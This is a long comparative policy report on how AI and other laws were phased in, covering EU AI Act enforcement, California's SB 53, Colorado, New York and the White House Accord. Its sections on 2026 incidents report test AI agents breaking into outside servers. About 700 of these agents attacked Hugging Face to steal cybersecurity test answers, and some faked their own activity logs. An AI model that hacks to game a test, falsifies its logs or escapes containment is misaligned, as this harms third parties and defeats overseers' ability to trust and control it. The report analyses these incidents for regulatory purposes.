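Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model in the EU. It can also fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers. Before ordering a measure, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

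The Commission adopted the detailed procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026)), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The delay probably did no harm, because the first requests for information did not go out until two weeks later.

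When the Commission evaluates a model, it can require the same access the provider's employees have, including to the source code and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. If the matter is urgent, it can keep a model off the market before opening a case. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

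The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a breach continues, the five years begin only when it ends. The Commission could fine a company that had no copyright policy in October 2025 and still had none in September 2026. If the company had adopted a policy in July 2026, the Commission would probably have trouble fining it for the earlier months, because the article on fines did not yet apply.

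### Who does the work

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the team for regulation and compliance. Virkkunen had earlier told Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit. By any of these counts, the unit is much smaller than the Irish data protection regulator, which has 295 staff.

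The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

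Political pressure could also slow the office down. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most of the developers that matter for the AI Act are American, so they may expect the US government to support them, as it supported X in its case over the Digital Services Act.

### The first requests

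In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. One of these break-ins happened in July, days before the Commission's powers began. Much of the early enforcement has been about these incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information, by Mätzler's account |
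| 29 August | Virkkunen confirms the requests |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson says that it could recall models "in extreme cases" |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| By 24 November | The Commission asks both companies for more details |

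Reports differ on the date of the first requests. Mätzler, whose clients include providers, gives the exact date, while others give the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests or just the end of August. More than 30 providers received one, according to Cornelißen. The requests covered safety, security, copyright and transparency, and providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The AI Office evidently expected companies to have used the year to check whether the rules covered them, write their documentation, and sign the Code or find another way to comply.

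It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, lists both. But the Commission named no recipients, and Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). A spokesperson also said the requests went mainly to companies without such contact, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably got formal requests only later.

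If so, companies that talked to the AI Office informally faced formal questions later than those that did not. That is a sensible use of a small staff if the informal talks produce good information, but the AI Office found the voluntary documents inadequate and had to send formal requests anyway.

The questions became more specific over the autumn. Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the first requests asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

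The Commission made its first request 22 days after its powers began, whereas the first large fines over cookies came two and a half years after the GDPR applied. This comparison overstates the Commission's speed, since asking a question is much easier than defending a fine. In late November the civil society letter still urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removing models from the market.

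### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies before a model goes on sale. Constantin reports the view that an exemption for research excludes testing from the Act.

The Act's text strongly supports that view. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Huxiu concludes that these definitions together make the duties on testing, security and incident reports depend on a launch. A model that a company never releases would then have no provider in the Act's sense, and nobody would owe the Commission a report about it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, raised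 the same doubt in September about OpenAI's incident report.

The opposing argument is that a company may already have duties if it lets its own staff work with an unreleased frontier model. The Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk (European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)). But putting a system into service means using it in the EU for its intended purpose, and an experiment in a Californian laboratory is hard to fit into that definition. A preamble is also not binding by itself.

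Other provisions concern the time before launch. Providers must assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which they can know before training is finished. These rules would make little sense if the Act ignored everything that happens before a launch. A company can reply that they apply only to models it goes on to release, not to abandoned prototypes.

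The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. An agent that escapes its test environment and enters another company's servers is acting in the real world, but an unplanned escape doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission's best argument may depend on which models were involved. Stan described one of the two models in the July incident as OpenAI's flagship. If that model was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for models before launch would not protect the company. Under the 2025 guidelines, an internal version with weaker safeguards would still count as the same model if it came from the same original training run. But the guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and a court need not follow them.

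Even if the Commission won the argument, some of its powers, such as recall, would achieve little against a model that never went on sale. It could still fine the company or order it to contain its tests better. Criminal law already forbids breaking into other people's computers, but it mostly applies after the damage is done, and prosecutors would have to decide which person had committed the crime.

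A year of informal supervision did not settle the question, and the Commission has so far not had to settle it because the companies have cooperated. If the Commission fines either company over a test, the company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, as X did with its own.

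## AI rules in the United States: three state laws and a voluntary accord

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. California already had a law on reporting dangerous AI incidents when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. State officials decided that the break-in did not qualify under that law. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, and in September 2026 it signed voluntary commitments with leading AI companies.

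| Instrument | Adopted | Start date | Preparation window | Who can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026; never applied | 20 months, extended to 25 | State Attorney General |
| Colorado's replacement law | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 7 months | State Attorney General |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months | State Attorney General |
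| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 12 months | State Attorney General |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | 3 and 4 months | Nobody |

### Colorado repeals a law that never applied

Colorado's AI Act covered many of the same uses as the EU's high-risk rules, such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those organisations also had to assess each system's impact and tell people when it helped make an important decision about them. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with a letter asking legislators to improve it before it took effect, so companies knew from the start that the text might change.

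Business groups and technology companies pressed for changes during the long wait before the Act was due to take effect. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in spring 2025 and again in a special session that August, when they only postponed the start date. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the Act. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the new start date, Colorado repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law focuses more on the outcomes of automated decisions than on the technology, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026).

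The new start date is also uncertain. The Attorney General scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October, so even if the final version came out immediately afterwards, companies would have it for less than ten weeks before the start date. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also reported that enforcement was on hold because of xAI's lawsuit, although the suit challenged the old Act.

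An employer that set up impact assessments in 2024 paid to prepare for a law that no longer exists. From the governor's letter alone, the employer could reasonably have put the chance of repeal above 15%, roughly the point at which waiting became cheaper in the earlier worked example.

### How SB 53 became a small law

California's law, SB 53, grew out of a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The earlier bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required yearly outside audits of leading developers and a means of shutting their models down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were hypothetical. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based SB 53 on them.

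SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, these companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model, for which an ordinary system card is enough;
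- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- give staff who assess such risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not prescribe how a company should measure or reduce this risk.

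The Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it. Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments, and late changes narrowed which employees the whistleblower rules protect, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This bargaining took place before Newsom signed the bill, whereas in Colorado it took place after the bill was signed.

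Legislators gave little thought to the three-month window. SB 53 contains no start date, and new California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January. The legislature was in recess until after that date, so opponents could not get state lawmakers to amend or postpone the law before it took effect.

### What developers changed before 1 January

In *Silent Revision*, a study at the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. All twelve had published a first version or a draft by the end of February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. The study lists no new framework from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia between the signing and the date the law took effect.

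Two companies, Anthropic and xAI, did publish new documents. On 19 December Anthropic released a separate compliance document, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail such plans. On 30 December xAI replaced its framework. It kept 39 of the previous version's 43 commitments unchanged, strengthened three, weakened one and added five.

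This is good evidence that SB 53 could start quickly because large developers already did most of what it required them to do in public. Legislators wrote in the bill that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, though not all of them reported consistently. Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, described the bill as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments.

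By contrast, California delayed a more demanding AI law that autumn, moving the start of its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. The act required large providers of image, audio and video generators to build systems for marking their output and a free tool for detecting it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* covers both laws.

Comparing two cases is inconclusive, because SB 53 had other advantages. It covers only a handful of rich companies, one of which had endorsed it. The evidence is also limited to duties that outsiders can observe. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised report on incidents in January 2027 at the earliest. These reporting duties were the newer ones, and nobody outside the state government can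 tell how many companies were ready for them.

Zhu's later data give a reason to doubt that the law has made frameworks more dependable. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the three revisions before 2026, Zhu found that a reader could not fully identify 60% of the changes to individual commitments from the company's own account of the revision. In the five revisions since, the share was 67%. The duty to justify changes brought no visible improvement, though the samples are small and language models did much of the coding, with no second human coder to check it.

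The law may even have lowered one standard. Microsoft had promised to reconsider its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to every twelve, explaining that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require a yearly review.

### The first complaint

On 10 February 2026, less than six weeks after California's AI safety law began to apply, Nolan (2026) reported the first public allegation of a breach. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, which OpenAI disputed.

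OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods, and that the model lacked this autonomy. The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public since.

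The dispute arises because the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. xAI's framework of December 2025 would have allowed a model's release only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. In the June 2026 version, xAI replaced that limit with a general judgement about acceptable risk. Zhu found 44 significant changes in that revision and no published explanation for any of them. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the statute does not define a "material" change.

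The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, compared with 3% under the EU's AI Act. A company that had to spend $200,000 to meet a requirement, and cared only about the fine, would comply only if it thought the chance of a penalty was above 20%. Large developers probably care more about their reputations than about the fine.

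Finding a breach also depends largely on luck. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A non-profit was able to make the allegation against OpenAI only because the company had published both its framework and the model's safety report.

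### An incident that was not reportable

About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers in a break-in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Some had faked parts of their own activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Under the law's definition, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills rather than deception, so the faked logs arguably fell outside that exception. The state would still have had to show that the logs materially increased catastrophic risk.

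A longer preparation window would not have changed this unless legislators had used it to rewrite the definition. Wiener believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so. The bill's outside auditors would at least not have needed OpenAI's permission. The investigators who examined the break-in had to agree not to study how well the company had responded to it.

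Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the incident. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California needed to improve. It also treated basic matters, such as how detailed a framework must be, as undecided. The guidance lag has therefore lasted longer than the three-month window, though companies that write their own standards can manage without guidance more easily than most.

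### New York rewrites its bill to match

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. It would have taken effect 90 days after signing and required developers to report events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

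Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, after technology companies had lobbied against it and legislators had promised to amend it the following year. The agreed changes brought it much closer to California's SB 53, removing the ban on risky releases and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

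Large developers that already comply with SB 53 have little need for a year's notice of a similar law. The time is probably more useful to the state, which has to staff its new office. The delay also gave opponents a year to seek a federal override. Leading the Future, a political group funded by investors and technology executives, chose Alex Bores, the bill's author, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

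In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modelled on the other two states' laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He argued that the states had to act because Congress and the president would not.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress have tried twice to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on enforcement from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to block one.

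In March 2026 the White House published the policies it wants Congress to enact in place of state rules. Hayden notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) that the administration defended these policies by attacking the Colorado and New York laws as "woke". OpenAI has long preferred a national policy, while Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a law at least as strict on catastrophic risks.

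Opponents also argue that the California and New York bills are unconstitutional. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, contend that the bills would impose costs on the whole country that far outweigh their local benefits. The argument is weaker against SB 53 than it would have been against SB 1047, because publishing a document that most developers had already written costs little.

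The threat of an override did not lead developers to wait, because they had already done most of the work SB 53 required. Trump signed his order three weeks before the law began to apply, and companies could reasonably have put the chance of it being overridden well above 15%, but waiting would have saved them very little. In Colorado, waiting would have saved employers and lenders the cost of a whole compliance programme.

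### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general) with President Trump. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

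The time allowed for hiring auditors is almost the same as SB 53's preparation window, but outside audits are a bigger requirement. Wiener dropped them, along with other provisions of SB 1047, after the veto, and SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. The developers on the list already had safety staff, so the auditors are probably the main addition.

Nobody can fine a company for breaking the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers with false promises, but it is uncertain whether a commitment made to the president would count. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so a company that meets it will have hired an auditor before the standards for its controls are settled.

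## What the cases share and where they differ

The windows below run from adoption to the application date, rounded to whole months.

| Case | Planned window | Actual window | What was late | Main response of firms | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 months | 25 months | Guidance on consent; decisions in cross-border cases | Changed privacy policies and cut vendors in the last weeks | Vendor use fell 15%, then recovered by the end of 2018 |
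| MiFID II | 32 months | 44 months | ESMA's register of instruments; technical rules | Set up internalisers before the dark-trading caps began | Little trading moved to public order books |
| Chemicals (REACH) | Up to 137 months to register | Unchanged | Firms' data; Commission decisions on hazardous substances | Filed late, often with weak data; switched to similar chemicals | Use of listed chemicals fell, often before the ban |
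| Medical devices | 38 months | 50 months; up to 141 for older devices | Notified bodies, guidance, firms' files | Kept old certificates, applied just before the cut-off, cut product ranges | 55 certificates per 100 applications by February 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 26 months; 38 for regulated products | 42 months; 50 for regulated products | Standards, guidelines, national authorities | Lobbied for later dates; little evidence on preparation | The exemption for older systems now covers more of them |
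| AI Act, general-purpose models | 14 months | 14 months, then 12 without fines | Code of Practice, scientific panel | 26 companies signed the Code by the start date | Formal questions since August 2026, no fine yet |
| Colorado AI Act | 20 months | Never applied | A settled text | Lobbied for changes; xAI sued | Legislators replaced it in May 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 3 months | 3 months | Detail on what a framework must contain | Large developers mostly carried on as before | One public allegation of a breach, no known penalty |

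The length of the preparation window doesn't explain which dates held. California gave developers three months and the EU gave websites 25, and both laws started on time. MiFID II, the device rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules allowed between 26 and 38 months, and lawmakers postponed all three. Websites could rewrite their privacy policies without waiting for anyone, but the three postponed laws relied on a register, a certificate or a technical standard that only the state, or a body working on its behalf, could supply.

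The high-risk rules are a borderline case, because a provider may comply without a harmonised standard. Lawmakers therefore had more choice about postponing them than about postponing MiFID II, where regulators could not have processed the data. Colorado doesn't fit the pattern at all, since employers there needed little from the state except a final text. Legislators moved the date because they could not agree on that text.

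### When firms act

Firms mostly acted near the deadline. Half of the websites that Degeling and colleagues followed updated their privacy policies in May 2018, many lead companies under REACH filed in the last days, and device manufacturers more than doubled their applications in the months around the 2024 cut-off. Brokers and trading firms set up their new internalisers shortly before MiFID II's caps began.

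When firms comply may depend more on how long the work takes than on procrastination. A site can remove a vendor in an afternoon, so it loses nothing by waiting. A plastics manufacturer that has to reformulate its products cannot wait, and sales of the listed phthalates had fallen steeply by their sunset date. Device certification takes more than a year, but the 2024 deadline was only for the application, so manufacturers that applied at the last moment still left themselves about as much time as the legal step required.

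California is the clearest exception, because large developers had published safety frameworks before legislators passed SB 53. Three other cases are no test of the claim, because Colorado's enforcement date never arrived, the date for the AI Act's high-risk rules is a year away, and outsiders cannot see when model developers did most of their work to comply with the Act.

There is less evidence that late guidance leaves firms that comply early worse off, although the mechanism is plausible. A website that built its consent forms on draft guidelines risked having to redo the work, as did an AI provider that designed its own accuracy tests. But nobody has measured how much work firms redid in any of these cases. The best examples involve changes to the law itself: Colorado employers paid for impact assessments under an Act that no longer exists, and some companies prepared for MiFID II duties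 from which lawmakers later exempted them.

California doesn't fit this pattern either, since a company that writes its own framework has little to redo. For general-purpose models, the Code came late, but the year without fines gave companies time to adapt to it. In the chemicals case, slow decisions rather than slow guidance hurt early movers. Metalworking firms covered by a pending application legally kept using trichloroethylene for years, while competitors that had switched early had already paid for the change.

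### Who gains from a postponement

When lawmakers postponed MiFID II, they gave every firm another year, including those that had not started preparing. The first postponement of the device rules and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act did the same. Colorado's delay also helped employers that had done nothing, although its cause was political.

Relief can be made conditional, as later device legislation shows. In 2023 lawmakers extended old certificates only for manufacturers that applied for a new one and signed a contract with a notified body. Trichloroethylene users likewise needed an application, either their own or their supplier's, to continue past the sunset date. Firms could easily meet both conditions with a weak application, but the conditions excluded firms that took no step. The GDPR, SB 53 and the general-purpose rules were not postponed, so they offer no evidence of who would have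 gained from a postponement.

Grandfathering raises the value of old stock when that stock lasts. Old coal plants and trucks with pre-2007 engines kept earning money for years, and thousands of old device certificates became worth more when new ones were hard to get. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, explains how an exemption can leave a firm better off than it was before the law. If a ban applies only to new manufacturers, existing ones avoid a loss and also gain protection from competition.

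Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011) point out in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief* that a strict standard for new firms achieves little if generous relief for existing firms keeps new ones out of the market. They recommend setting the standard and the relief together, which may mean a milder standard with a less generous exemption. The EU did the opposite with high-risk AI, at least for hiring and credit software sold to private companies. It kept most of the duties for new systems and extended the exemption to anything launched before December 2027.

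The claim about old stock fits the other cases poorly. Website operators had no comparable stock to protect. Providers of general-purpose models had an exemption that ends in August 2027, but the launches of August 2025 show no obvious rush to qualify for it. A developer gains little from a two-year exemption for a model it will replace within a year or two.

### Whether firms should get relief at all

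Most lawyers and officials in these cases took it for granted that firms deserve time to adjust. Kaplow (1986) argued against that assumption in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*. Governments normally leave firms to handle other risks, such as a fall in demand or a better product from a competitor, through insurance or by spreading ownership among many shareholders. He saw no economic reason to treat the risk of a new law differently.

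His later paper explains the reasoning with the example of floods. If the government pays half of all flood losses, people build too much on flood plains because they ignore the half that somebody else will pay. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects an exemption when regulators ban its product will make too much of it beforehand. One that expects no relief has a reason to cut production as soon as it suspects the product is harmful, perhaps years before any ban.

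For the same amount of help to existing firms, Kaplow considered compensation better than grandfathering, and grandfathering better than delay, because a delay also lets new products escape the rule. He thought a rule was especially easy to escape when a delay was combined with a lasting exemption for anything built before the new date. The AI Act's high-risk rules now have that structure.

He preferred applying part of a rule at once to applying all of it later. Suppose that a rule at strictness x, between 0 and 1, brings society a net benefit of

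B(x) = 2x − x².

The first steps in strictness bring the most benefit and the last ones very little. The full rule yields B(1) = 1, while a rule at 90% strictness yields B(0.9) = 1.8 − 0.81 = 0.99, so relaxing it by a tenth loses only 1% of the benefit. A delay that gives existing firms 10% relief reduces the benefit by about 10%, because society loses the whole rule for that time. These figures are invented, and some requirements, such as certification, can't be partly applied. But lawmakers could have applied MiFID II and the AI Act in part by starting some provisions on time, such as MiFID II's conduct rules or the AI Act's duty on employers to tell workers about high-risk systems.

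Shavell, who wrote the main reply, accepted Kaplow's conclusion where firms pay for the harm they cause, as under a tax, but not where a standard makes them replace durable equipment whatever the cost. Kaplow wrote in 2003 that readers had taken his 1986 article for advocacy of particular rules, partly because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". He also acknowledged that people sometimes misjudge risks, and that discouraging production in advance does harm if regulators go on to ban a beneficial product. Even then, he thought, it can be better for firms to have built less of the equipment that the ban will make worthless.

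Much of this debate concerns losses on past investments, but MiFID II and the device rules were postponed because firms could not yet comply. Banks could not report to a register that did not exist, and planning ahead would not have given device makers a notified body in 2018. Kaplow's argument is therefore weak against those delays and much stronger against the exemption for old hiring software, whose vendors have known since 2021 roughly what the EU wanted. It also becomes stronger with each extension, as firms learn to expect the next one.

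### Compliance without penalties

The GDPR offers the best evidence that compliance fades when penalties don't follow, though it is far from proof. Websites cut the number of vendors they used, returned to the earlier number within months, and cut it again around a French enforcement deadline. Many companies never updated their REACH registrations. In California, developers explained changes to their frameworks no better after SB 53 required them to justify those changes than they had before.

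Under device rules, a manufacturer cannot legally sell without a valid certificate, so compliance depends less on fines. The same is partly true of chemicals after a sunset date. Legal use of trichloroethylene in metal cleaning ended when the permissions ran out, without widespread fines. When the state is slow in these cases, the result is queues and extensions, whereas slow enforcement of the GDPR left firms free to carry on as before.

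Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules resemble the GDPR more than the device rules, because providers of hiring or credit software will assess their own compliance. It is not yet clear whether compliance with the rules for general-purpose models was weaker in the year without fines. The only hint from MiFID II is that trading venues were still sending late data in 2020. There was no compliance with Colorado's first Act that could have faded.

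### What delay buys

Avoiding shortages is the strongest reason for delay, and the device extension is the clearest example, though nobody counted how many devices would have been unavailable to patients without it. The argument doesn't apply as easily to other technologies. A bank that cannot use a particular credit-scoring program for six months, for example, can go back to its previous method.

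Delays have a mixed record of producing better rules. During MiFID II's extra year, the Commission stopped brokers from rebuilding their banned networks as linked internalisers. Trading moved to other internalisers anyway, and lawmakers later reversed most of the rule on paying for research. Even people who think the AI Act's high-risk rules are too heavy disagree about postponing them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment's changes are "more cosmetic than real", so the EU has mainly gained time. That seems a little harsh, since the amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component, but the core duties on providers remain.

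Small firms benefit from extra time if it comes with instructions, as Stern's research on American devices and small companies' replies to the Commission's 2025 consultation both suggest. Without instructions, a later date mostly postpones the rush to comply. The people a law protects, such as investors or job applicants, also wait longer, and the Commission did not estimate the harm from this delay for either MiFID II or the high-risk rules.

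### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these laws covered a whole market at once, so researchers had no unaffected firms to use as a comparison. The best estimates come from exceptions, such as shares just below the limit on dark trading or Sweden's detailed chemicals register. Even the size of the Swedish effect is uncertain. No comparable estimate exists for devices or either part of the AI Act.

Surveys provide some of the missing information, but firms are reporting on themselves and often want to influence the reader. Notified bodies blame incomplete files while manufacturers blame notified bodies, and both explanations can be true.

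The pandemic also makes the effects of delay harder to judge. Lawmakers gave it as their reason for moving the device rules from 2020 to 2021, but notified bodies were still far behind in early 2021. It is impossible to know how many certificates they would have issued in a normal year, or whether lawmakers would have needed to postpone the rules anyway. ECHA's figures on chemical sales also run to 2021, so weak demand during the pandemic may explain some of the later falls.

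These eight cases also cannot show how often delays happen. They were chosen largely because something was late, and laws that start without trouble attract few studies.

### Deadlines for officials

Mastrodimos (2023) reports in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* that US federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines that Congress had set between 1995 and 2014, more than half of the total. Some were impossible to meet from the start. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to rule on a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. By 2012 the Department of Energy, the applicant, had about $25 million left for a process that it expected to cost $14 million a month. Sometimes agencies never issue the required rule at all, as Bertelli and Doherty (2019) note in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*.

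In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell assembled data on how Congress uses deadlines and found that they speed agencies up, but only modestly. They also found that agencies facing a deadline more often issue interim final rules, which take effect before the usual public consultation, and that they move staff away from work that has no deadline. The comparison between rules with and without deadlines is imperfect because Congress tends to set deadlines for the more important rules, which may take longer anyway.

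Drug approval is the main test of whether haste makes decisions worse. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide by set deadlines, now six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that approvals piled up just before these deadlines. The drugs approved then had more safety problems later, such as withdrawals and severe warnings. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that rushing does the most harm to the last steps, when officials settle the label warnings and how to manage the remaining risks.

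An earlier version of this research shows how fragile the numbers are. Carpenter first reported in 2008 that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. After the FDA found mistakes, he revised the figures to 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings changes the ratio substantially.

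In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran the 2012 article's analysis with corrected data and additional controls, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's reputation was at stake, but the objection is reasonable because a drug that takes reviewers until the last week may simply be a harder case.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. The pattern is unlikely to arise because these drugs are harder to review, since a drug's difficulty has little to do with the date. Companies choose when to apply, so this is not a perfect experiment, but based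 on this evidence, haste more likely than not causes harm.

### Remedies compared

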